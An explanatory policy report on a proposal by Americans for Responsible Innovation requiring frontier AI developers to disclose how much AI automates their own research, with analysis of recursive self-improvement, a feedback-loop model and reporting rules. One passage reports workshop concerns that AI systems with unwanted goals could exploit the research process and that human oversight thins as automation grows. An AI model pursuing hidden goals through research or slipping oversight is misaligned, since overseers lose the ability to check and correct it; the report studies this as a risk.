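# The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal on disclosing how AI is used to build new AI models

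## What did ARI propose, and what is it about?

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group that works on AI policy, proposed that companies building the most capable AI models disclose to the federal government how they use AI to develop new ones. The framework would give federal officials a closer view of AI's role in that work, DiMolfetta reported on the news site Defense One on October 26 in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind new models. ARI objects that the evidence of how far this has gone stays inside the companies, which have reasons to keep it private.

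ARI had already proposed the idea on August 10 in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law by Iskandar Haykel, a senior policy analyst, and Morgan C. Plummer, the vice president of policy design and delivery. The plan has three parts. Under "standards", the government would set minimum requirements for the safety documents that large developers publish. Under "assurance", government examiners would check that developers meet those requirements. Under "transparency", developers would file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their own research, and an extra report soon after any large change. The October framework covers the same subject as this third part, and the August plan already specifies how the reporting would work, including which figures a company would report.

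Neither document has legal force. ARI presents the blueprint as a signal of its legislative intent and will not take a position on any bill until it has read the statutory language.

AI disclosure rules usually focus on the product, covering what a model can do, how the developer tested it, and what went wrong after release. ARI wants the government to examine the production process too, including during months when there is no new product.

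### Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI is primarily an advocacy group, though it also publishes research. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, an April 2026 story about a House bill that ARI supports, described it as an AI policy advocacy group. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure requirements for the largest AI models. Chris MacKenzie, ARI's communications chief, argued that transparency gives companies a reason to compete on safety and privacy.

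ARI has worked on disclosure for some time. Its list of papers, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Research*, includes an April 2025 ranking of seven well-known models on 21 measures of transparency, from user documentation to risk and evaluation. The list also covers chatbots and children, the electricity demand of data centers, screening of orders for synthetic genes, human control of autonomous weapons, and jobs. ARI took up the automation of AI research fairly recently.

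ARI's president, Brad Carson, treats AI as an industry that should have rules like any other. The press release for the blueprint, Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, quotes him praising the "remarkable work" of the leading laboratories and then comparing them with automakers, banks and drug companies, which are all already subject to federal rules. The group's standing positions, set out in its *Our Priorities*, are consistent with this view. ARI opposes federal preemption (a national law that overrides state AI laws) unless strong federal safeguards come with it. It also wants legal protection for employees of AI companies who warn of dangers.

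The blueprint would set minimum federal requirements and leave states free to demand more. The requirements would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them. They would apply only to a handful of well-funded developers, where ARI thinks the most serious risks lie.

In May 2026, before the disclosure proposal, the Trump administration was considering which AI models the government should review. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended that the government select developers rather than individual models. ARI argued that a current system's abilities depend on the combination of the underlying model, the computing power behind it, and the "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A rule that applies to one model misses changes in computing power and scaffolding, and it can't take effect until there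 is a model to review. Quarterly reporting on research automation only makes sense as a rule that applies to the company, because such a rule can cover what the company does between one model and the next.

ARI's account of what the government cannot see comes from an advocate in the debate over AI regulation.

### How AI systems help to build AI

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies and tests advanced AI, published its *Technical primer* on November 30, 2026. The primer calls the practice "AI R&D automation" and defines it as the growing delegation of AI research work to AI systems. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision, do much of this work. They write and run code, fix research infrastructure, and carry out experiments.

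In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Without agents, she writes the scripts, starts a set of small training runs, finds the next morning that one has crashed, searches the logs for the cause, restarts it, and plots the results. With agents, she describes the question in a paragraph, and an agent writes the scripts and launches the runs. When one run fails, the agent finds the fault in the data pipeline, fixes it and tries again. It returns a table of results and perhaps a suggestion for the next test. The researcher still decides whether to trust the results and whether to test the idea in a larger and much more expensive run.

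The institute describes roughly that division of labor. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test ideas, but people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI, for example, announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

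Recursive self-improvement is the end point of this process, though people often use the term too loosely. The AI Security Institute reserves it for full automation, where better AI does the research that produces still better AI without needing human intervention. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

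The phrase applies only when there is a feedback loop, in which the research produces a system that is better at research, and people are no longer involved in that loop. AI companies arguably meet much of the first condition already, because each generation of agents helps to build a more capable one. They do not meet the second while staff choose the questions and decide what goes into the next model. Even a loop without people would not necessarily speed up without limit, and the institute notes reasons why progress could slow as well as reasons why it could accelerate.

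Salvaggio calls the idea of self-improvement speculative and asks what the "self" is supposed to be. He has some reason to ask, since a model does not rewrite itself in the way the phrase suggests. A company trains a new model, using chips, data, money and the labor of both staff and older models. If anything improves itself here, it is the company together with its models. But this objection is only to the word, and it does not affect the feedback loop.

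The harder problem is distinguishing routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Jackson discusses this in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, and also considers which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. There are many intermediate stages between an agent that repairs a broken pipeline and an agent that runs a whole research program, and no obvious point at which one practice becomes the other. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out, though they thought better access to indicators of automation would help.

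Under ARI's disclosure program, a developer would report how much of the work of building new AI models its AI systems do, and the government could track changes in that figure. The developer would not have to declare whether recursive self-improvement had begun, so the program avoids the question of how to define it.

### Four terms in the blueprint

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. ARI needs a countable measure for legal purposes, so it uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, and a model counts as soon as the developer starts a training run meant to reach that number. A chip running nonstop at 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days.

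ARI concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The regulator would therefore have to review the threshold on a fixed schedule, and ARI wants it to eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do.

**Internal deployment** is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before the public has access to it. ARI's blueprint uses "deploy" to mean both this and the ordinary sense of releasing a model to customers, so its duties apply no matter who uses the model or where. The wider meaning is essential for research automation because the agents that build the next model work inside the company, and some of them may run on models that nobody outside has seen. A law that took effect only at public release would apply to those agents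 late or never.

A **safety framework** is a document in which a developer explains how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Three states already require such frameworks, by ARI's count. ARI regards those laws as necessary first steps, but objects that nothing in them guarantees that a framework is any good. Under the blueprint each framework would have to meet federal minimum standards in five areas:

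- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns by foreign states
- autonomy, which includes loss of human control over a system

For each area, the developer would describe its tests and explain why they suffice, state the thresholds at which it must respond, and specify when it will notify federal authorities. Research automation therefore comes up twice in ARI's plan. A company commits in its safety framework to what it will do if automation reaches a certain level, then reports the level it has reached in its quarterly disclosure. Without that report, the commitment is of limited use to a regulator.

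**CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models and the nearest American counterpart to the British institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks. ARI's standing recommendations include that Congress strengthen CAISI and write it into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have a technical role, contributing analysis to the safety standards and helping the regulator define frontier models by their capabilities. ARI does not name CAISI as the regulator, and leaves open whether one authority, such as the Commerce Department, should hold all the powers or several agencies should divide them.

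### From August to October

ARI released the blueprint shortly after a run of AI-related cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Rocco said in a press release that those incidents prompted its release. By then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation, Congress was considering several measures, and the administration was privately preparing its own framework.

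On September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other organizations in a letter to the leaders and members of the Senate. Its tone was much sharper than Carson's in August. The signatories wrote that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves state powers intact. These demands closely match the first two parts of the blueprint, but the letter barely covers the third. The signatories called for independent evaluation of AI development and examination of models before internal use, but did not ask for regular reports on research automation.

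By mid-October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had held its first meeting. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported on October 16 that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks and had asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents. The ARI framework that DiMolfetta described ten days later concerns routine research, whereas incident reports cover cases where something has gone wrong.

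## Why single out AI that does AI research?

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) covers five risk areas but proposes a separate disclosure program for only one, the automation of AI research. ARI gives three reasons. First, automated research can speed up the other four dangers, perhaps too much for the government to revise its safety standards in time. Second, people oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, so good reporting becomes more necessary while there is less opportunity to set it up. Third, outsiders cannot tell whether the process is accelerating out of control or stalling, because the evidence stays inside the companies.

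The argument about speed needs the most support, since it depends on a forecast.

### Would faster AI research increase the other dangers?

Automating AI research affects how fast all of AI's abilities improve, whereas testing a model's ability to help with bioweapons or hacking measures only that ability. The AI Security Institute similarly argues in its primer that automation could bring forward capabilities that help with cyberattacks or the misuse of biology, and that the faster progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards.

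ARI assumes that AI that is good at AI research will be good at other things too. Experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society disagreed about this at a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Some found it self-evident. Others expected that models would need costly new data for each field, and pointed out that in many fields even the best experts have to learn by trial and error. If the second group is right, a company could fully automate its own research and still have models of limited use in a biology laboratory, where experiments can't be rushed. Governments would then have some time to respond.

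That delay would probably be shortest for hacking, which happens in software and draws on the same coding skills as AI research. So ARI's claim that automation can accelerate "every covered risk domain" is more convincing for some areas than for others. Automation could also speed up safety research, in which case the danger would depend on which kind of work speeds up more.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

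Economists have begun to describe the loop with equations. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and seven other economists wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which works through a series of simple models. The one below is about as simple as possible.

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. Let R stand for all the research effort so far. The model assumes that

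A = R^r

where r measures how well research pays off. It also assumes that the company's stock of chips stays fixed and that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI systems now work twice as fast, because A has doubled. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if r is below 1.

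Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| Returns to research | First three doublings (months) | Efficiency after one year | Efficiency after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 5.8 times the start | no finite value |
| r = 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 4 times | 16 times |
| r = 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | 3 times | 5 times |

With r = 2, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 20.5 months. This is impossible in practice, so some assumption of the model must fail before then. The model still helps show what a regulator would face.

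ARI wants the government to revise its safety standards on a fixed cycle but does not say how long the cycle should be. If it were a year, software would be three times as efficient by the first review if r = 0.5, and almost six times as efficient if r = 2. Standards written a year earlier might well be out of date in either case. In the second year, efficiency grows by only another two-thirds if r = 0.5, which gives the regulator a chance to catch up, but if r = 2, the model breaks down before the second review.

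Doubling efficiency does not necessarily double the danger. A model might cross an important threshold in hacking ability after a small gain, or fail to cross it after a large one.

With quarterly filings, the regulator would learn sooner that it was falling behind, but the standards would not change any sooner. Under the blueprint, what examiners learn from following up a filing informs the next review. Until then, the government would have to rely on the thresholds in the company's own safety framework or issue an emergency order to halt development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI's argument about speed therefore supports a shorter or more flexible review cycle at least as much as it supports disclosure.

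### The case for acceleration

The model does not determine the value of r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms in the past. They concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns even with no additional chips, meaning that r could well be above 1. They also found possible ways around two further obstacles: training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing.

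The CSET workshop report describes how AI might speed up AI research. At first, AI automates a small part of the work and makes research as a whole perhaps 20% more productive. Better systems then take on harder tasks, and productivity rises to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times what people could achieve alone. Progress becomes so fast that AI also takes over the tasks that were hard to automate at first.

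The best recent evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

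In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He also noted that Ryan Greenblatt, a participant in CSET's workshop, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic is more guarded. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that handing development work to AI is already speeding it up, but that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

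METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. It falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. More importantly, even an exact figure of 2 would not show that the loop is running away. The figure compares one recent period with one earlier period, but in a runaway loop each doubling must come faster than the last. A single change from a slow trend to a faster one is compatible with any value of r. The model also requires chips, data and staff to be fixed, and Anthropic's were not.

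A change of technique may also explain part of the speed-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that three of its four measures of capability fit two straight lines better than the other patterns it tried. The line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rises two to three times as fast as the line for older models. Several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so Epoch AI could not separate their effects. The fourth measure did not accelerate. METR thought that causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now.

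### The case for bottlenecks

Skeptics mostly accept that AI speeds up AI research. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, regards self-improvement as real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but does not think it leads to a sudden takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, which corresponds to an r well below 1 in the model above. He argues that returns diminish sharply, ideas get harder to find, and keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources.

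Naam also argued that the data showed no runaway acceleration, but he was writing in September, before METR published its findings, which weaken that part of his case. They don't refute his argument about diminishing returns, because progress can speed up for a while as companies hand over more work to AI and then slow down once little is left to hand over. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and asks for better data.

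Some of the research may be hard to automate. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Kwa, a METR researcher, applies this kind of limit to coding at Anthropic. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and nothing could replace that work, then even instant, free code could at most double total output. If other work took a tenth of their time, output could rise at most tenfold.

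Choosing what to work on may well be the remaining bottleneck. Participants in the CSET workshop distinguished clean tasks, which are easy to specify and grade, from "messy" ones, which depend heavily on context or have no clear test of success. Deciding which of twenty promising ideas deserves a large training run is messy. METR's estimate for Anthropic mostly concerns well-defined tasks, so it is weak evidence about this bottleneck.

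The model also leaves out the limits of computing power. It treats research as pure thinking, so twice as much thinking always gives twice as much research. In practice, researchers need to test their ideas, often on the same chips that run the AI agents. If testing each promising idea takes a lot of computing power, doubling the number of agents mostly leaves more ideas waiting to be tested.

Training time can also limit this acceleration. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling would take about eight days, but training a model from scratch takes months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time". He shows mathematically that growth toward a vertical asymptote, as in the r = 2 case, is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and concludes that such growth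 is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches an asymptote. That would be enough to outpace a yearly review, so ARI's argument does not need an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

The workshop report also describes a possible "expanding pie", in which progress is very fast but keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. People would remain central to the research, even though AI did most of what they used to do.

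### Does automation reduce human oversight?

ARI claims that human oversight diminishes "precisely as automation grows". CSET's participants broadly agreed that this tends to happen, but didn't think it had to. Researchers could in principle follow closely what AI systems contribute, but they already found the output of 2025 systems difficult to understand fully. They expected that with more automation, fewer results would be in a form people can read, and people would have less time to read them. Competition also gives companies a reason not to slow down and check.

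If AI agents produce 200 results a day, ten people who can each check 20 can check them all. If the agents start to produce 2,000, the same people can check only a tenth, even though nobody has decided to supervise less. The company could choose to hire more reviewers or use other AI systems to do the checking, so automation alone does not determine how much gets checked.

People can also keep directing research that they no longer follow in detail. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. The person who picks an experiment still controls its purpose but may know little about the code that ran it.

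This matters more in AI research than in most other uses of AI, because the product is another AI system. The AI Security Institute notes that the more of the research AI does, the more each generation of models influences the next. An unnoticed fault in one model could affect how its successor is trained. Some of the workshop's participants raised the more speculative danger that AI systems with unwanted goals could use the research process to pursue those goals.

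ARI also thinks time is running out to set up disclosure. Starting early would give regulators a baseline they need. If reporting begins only once AI does nearly all the research, the government will not know how quickly oversight declined or what a company's checks looked like when people did most of the work. Fewer employees will also be able to explain the records.

### What outsiders cannot see

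ARI's claim that the evidence is held inside AI companies is well supported. CSET's report concluded that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The METR study shows how much difference internal data can make. In Mowshowitz's view, the data on public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress with no other change in pace, but adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation untenable.

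Anthropic voluntarily gave METR unusual access, but it had the right to redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern and arguably a reasonable safety concern. Readers learn that METR found no clear bottleneck, but they cannot check why because the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Confidential filings to a government could avoid this problem, because Anthropic's competitors would not see them.

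Access can also change the conclusion about whether models have crossed a company's own safety thresholds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

ARI is less convincing about incentives because it writes as if companies only want to hide how far automation has gone. A company may also want to exaggerate it. Salvaggio points out that METR's estimate appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom. Possible exaggeration strengthens the case for figures that an outsider can audit.

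### Would the filings settle the dispute?

Better data may not settle the disagreement. CSET's report warns that both sides can explain away evidence against their views. In 2025, for example, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks could mean that full automation is near, or only that companies have automated the easy tasks first.

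Some observations would still favor one view over the other. The most direct is how long each doubling of software efficiency takes when the supply of chips is roughly constant, or after correcting for its growth. CSET's report suggests measuring these gains by tracking how much computing a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance in training. Successive doublings that take 6, 4.2 and 3 months would support the case for acceleration, while doublings that take 6, 12 and 24 months would support the case for bottlenecks. The difference would take time to appear. After nine months in the model, efficiency is 3.2 times its starting level with r = 2 and 2.5 times with r = 0.5, and uncertainty as large as METR's could easily hide that gap.

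ARI's main example of an auditable measure is the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. This share measures an input to research, so it doesn't show how much progress the research produces. In the model, AI does all the work from the start, so the share would be 100% whether progress kept accelerating or stalled. Estimates of the human hours that AI replaced have the same limitation. To learn about r, the regulator would need to compare these figures with a measure of progress, and ARI does not list one.

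The filings could show more about which parts of the work people still do. CSET's report proposes comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much goes to those designed by people, which would indicate how far companies trust AI to choose the problems. ARI's compute figure might capture this, but only if the rules separate designing an experiment from running it. The report also recommends watching whether the gap between internal and public models widens and whether researchers keep moving into new kinds of work, as the "expanding pie" predicts. A fixed set of broad categories could easily miss that new work.

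METR's estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offered: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Uniform reporting across companies could also help distinguish between these explanations, because it would provide comparable internal data from several developers, which no voluntary study of a single company can do.

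The blueprint leaves the subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator, so the government could add a measure of research progress without a new law. But choosing that measure will be difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even well-measured past intervals cannot rule out a bottleneck that has not yet taken effect.

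## Who would have to report what, and when?

Companies that train very large models and spend heavily on training would have to file quarterly reports. A company would also have to file an extra report within four business days of a large change in the share of its research done by AI.

These rules and the others described below come from ARI's August blueprint. The thresholds, categories and deadlines in the October framework may differ. DiMolfetta reported that the framework appeared while the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

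### Which companies would have to report

ARI counts a company as a covered developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million over the past year on training AI models of any size. A company that has met the compute condition once continues to meet it unless the regulator raises the figure. But only the past year's spending counts, so a company that stopped training on a large scale would eventually no longer be covered.

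The spending condition would exclude a company that carried out one training run of 10^26 operations and little other training. Such a run takes about 28 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, which would cost about $56 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and the spending condition will matter more in keeping the number of companies covered small.

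ARI expects the rules to cover "a handful" of developers but doesn't name them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examines the five major developers that have been most vocal about regulation: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is another candidate. In February 2025, its Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI almost certainly meet both conditions, and Meta and Microsoft probably do. Developers rarely publish the compute or cost of a training run, so a definite list would require their own records.

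ARI does not say whether a foreign developer would have to file if it sells its models in the United States. ARI also does not say how the proposal would treat a company that further develops a very large model trained by someone else. Such a company might have an extremely capable model and a heavily automated research program without having performed 10^26 operations itself.

Existing laws mostly use the same compute figure but a different test of size, as the Center for Data Innovation describes:

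| Law or proposal | Training compute | Test of the company's size |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10^26 operations | $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| California, New York and Illinois laws; draft Great American AI Act in the US House | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million in revenue, for the strictest rules |
| European Union's AI Act | 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption that the developer can rebut | None |

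New York's law originally had a $100 million floor too, based on the cost of computing, but the state replaced it with California's wording in March 2026. A start-up with rich investors and no product could spend billions on training while earning almost nothing. A revenue test would exempt it from the strictest rules, while ARI's spending test would include it. This matters for research automation because a company with no customers uses AI only internally.

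### How the threshold would change

The 10^26 threshold has a weak technical basis. The Biden administration introduced it in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would then cover many ordinary systems instead of a few exceptional ones. The number of covered developers would grow more slowly, because one company can produce several models.

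As methods improve, though, capable models can fall below the line. In the simple model of the feedback loop, software became 3 times as efficient in a year with low returns to research and 5.8 times with high returns. If the compute needed to match a particular model fell by the same factor, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations a year later using 3.3 × 10^25 or 1.7 × 10^25. Both figures are well below ARI's line but above the European one.

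Companies that are already covered would stay covered as long as they kept spending, because each has already trained a model of the required size. But a new laboratory could spend $150 million on several efficient training runs, end up with a model as good as last year's best, and have nothing to report. The more compute automated research saves, the easier this becomes.

Developers can also obtain a capable model without a large training run, for example through distillation, in which they train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation adds that reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. A company could also greatly increase the number of research agents working on its next model, and the computing they used to think and write code would not count toward the threshold either.

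ARI doesn't say how often the regulator would review the compute threshold, or whether it should go up or down. There is reason to raise it as very large models become more common and to lower it as smaller ones become more efficient, but no single number can address both trends. ARI also doesn't provide for a review of the $100 million figure, even though that amount would buy more computing as costs fall.

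The capability-based definition that ARI eventually wants would cover small but capable models. The Center for Data Innovation also recommends such a definition, with the government consulting industry and updating it regularly. But a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, while finding out what a model can do requires training and testing it. If coverage depended on capability alone, a company might not learn that it had to report its research until the research was over. A workable rule might keep a compute threshold for the start of training and add a capability test for models that fall below it.

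CAISI, which would help the regulator define a frontier model, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since August. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. That independence matters to ARI's plan because whoever defines a frontier model helps decide which companies must file.

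### What a quarterly filing would contain

ARI's safety standards apply to individual models above the threshold, but the quarterly filing covers the developer's AI research in general, so work on smaller models would presumably count. It is less clear whether a large technology company would also have to include its AI research for advertising or speech recognition. If people still run most of that work, including it would make the automated share look smaller.

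Each filing would divide the research into four categories, which ARI describes as broad functions that should stay useful even if methods of AI development change. ARI names only one, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", which it considers less commercially sensitive than the others. The other three presumably include designing and training new models, but ARI doesn't define them.

Even the named category has no exact boundary. Suppose agents write a set of difficult hacking problems. The safety team uses them to test whether a model is dangerous, and the training team uses them to make the next model better at finding software flaws. The computing used to write the problems could reasonably count toward either the safety category or another one. The choice would affect two of the reported shares and what the public learns, because publication rules differ between categories.

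For each category, a developer would mainly report the share of computing used for autonomous work. If a category used 2 million chip-hours and autonomous work accounted for 240,000 of them, the share would be 12%. ARI prefers this kind of figure because an outsider can check it against records.

Companies could add their own estimates of researcher-equivalent hours, but only as a supplement. If agents finished a task overnight that the company thought would have taken one of its researchers a week, it might report 40 hours. The company has to guess how long the researcher would have taken, whereas the agents' computing leaves a record. In each filing, companies would also report on the state of human review, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

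ARI does not say how soon after the end of a quarter the report would be due, or when a newly covered company would first have to file. Such a company may not have kept the necessary records before the rules applied to it, in which case its first report would give the level of automation but not how it had changed.

### When a company would have to report sooner

A new agent could change how a laboratory works in a week, so ARI proposes a material-change filing in addition to the quarterly reports. This filing would contain auditable measures of the change and list any responses that the change had triggered under the company's safety framework. The two kinds of filing are modeled on the regular and special reports that public companies send to the US securities regulator.

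ARI does not define "material". The obvious approach is to set a minimum increase in the autonomous share of compute, but there are several ways to measure an increase, and they rank the same changes differently. The figures in this table are made up:

| Autonomous share of compute | Increase in percentage points | Growth of the autonomous share | Fall in the remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 3% | 2 | 3 times | 2% |
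| From 12% to 31% | 19 | 2.6 times | 22% |
| From 70% to 89% | 19 | 1.3 times | 63% |

A rule based on growth would give most weight to the first change, which is tiny. A rule based on percentage points would treat the second and third as equal. But if the work people still do limits the pace of research, the third change is probably the most important, because it removes nearly two-thirds of that work. A regulator could use two tests, such as a minimum percentage-point rise when automation is low and a minimum proportional fall in the share of work left to people when automation is high.

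It is also unclear whether a company would have to report a fall in automation before its next quarterly report. ARI's main text refers to a material "shift" in automation, which could go either way, but its summary of what a filing would contain mentions only "gains". A company might withdraw its agents from a category after finding that they had corrupted months of results. The autonomous share would fall sharply, and the regulator would have good reason to want to know why, but under the narrower wording the company could wait until the quarterly report to disclose it.

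The blueprint also contains two versions of the deadline. In the text, the four business days start when the developer discovers the change, but in the accompanying table they start when the change happens. Under the table's version, a company could miss the deadline before it noticed the change. The text's version has a more serious weakness, because the company largely controls when it discovers a change. A developer that calculated its shares only at the end of each quarter would find every change just in time for the regular report, and might never have to submit an extra one.

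ARI would require developers to keep internal records but sets no minimum frequency for calculating the figures. A rule that made companies calculate them every week, and started the reporting clock when each weekly figure was ready, would avoid both problems. It would also catch gradual changes, as long as the regulator specified that companies must compare each new figure with their last filing and not just with the previous week. If the autonomous share rose by two points a week, no single week's change might look material, but after ten weeks the share would be 20 points higher.

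### Who would see the filings

Both kinds of filing would go to the federal government in confidence. ARI asks for security controls that match the sensitivity of the contents. These controls are warranted because reports showing how each leading laboratory allocates its computing power and which parts of its research it has automated would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services.

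ARI leaves open whether several agencies would share the program. If they did, the office that received the filings might not be the one that revised the safety standards, so the law would have to allow the offices to share the reports. ARI doesn't say whether congressional committees or state regulators could see them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the three main bills before Congress in early December would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. That regulator would be a natural place to send the filings.

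Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. ARI relies on the Act's exemptions to protect trade secrets and other proprietary information. An agency normally has to release any part of a record that no exemption covers, so this protects less than exempting the filings altogether. Even if a material-change filing were heavily redacted, competitors might learn from its date when a company's research practices had changed. Congress could prevent this by exempting the filings as a whole, but that would make the program harder for journalists and researchers to scrutinize.

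The public would get summaries of only the safety, evaluation and oversight category. ARI considers this information less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. It does not specify who would write the summaries, how often they would appear, or whether they would include any figures.

This category may be a small part of a company's research. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety research in a sample week in July, or about 12% if only AI-driven research is counted. ARI's category is somewhat broader because it also includes evaluation and oversight. But the required summaries would still probably leave out most of the work that makes models more capable, and ARI's concern about runaway acceleration is mainly about that work.

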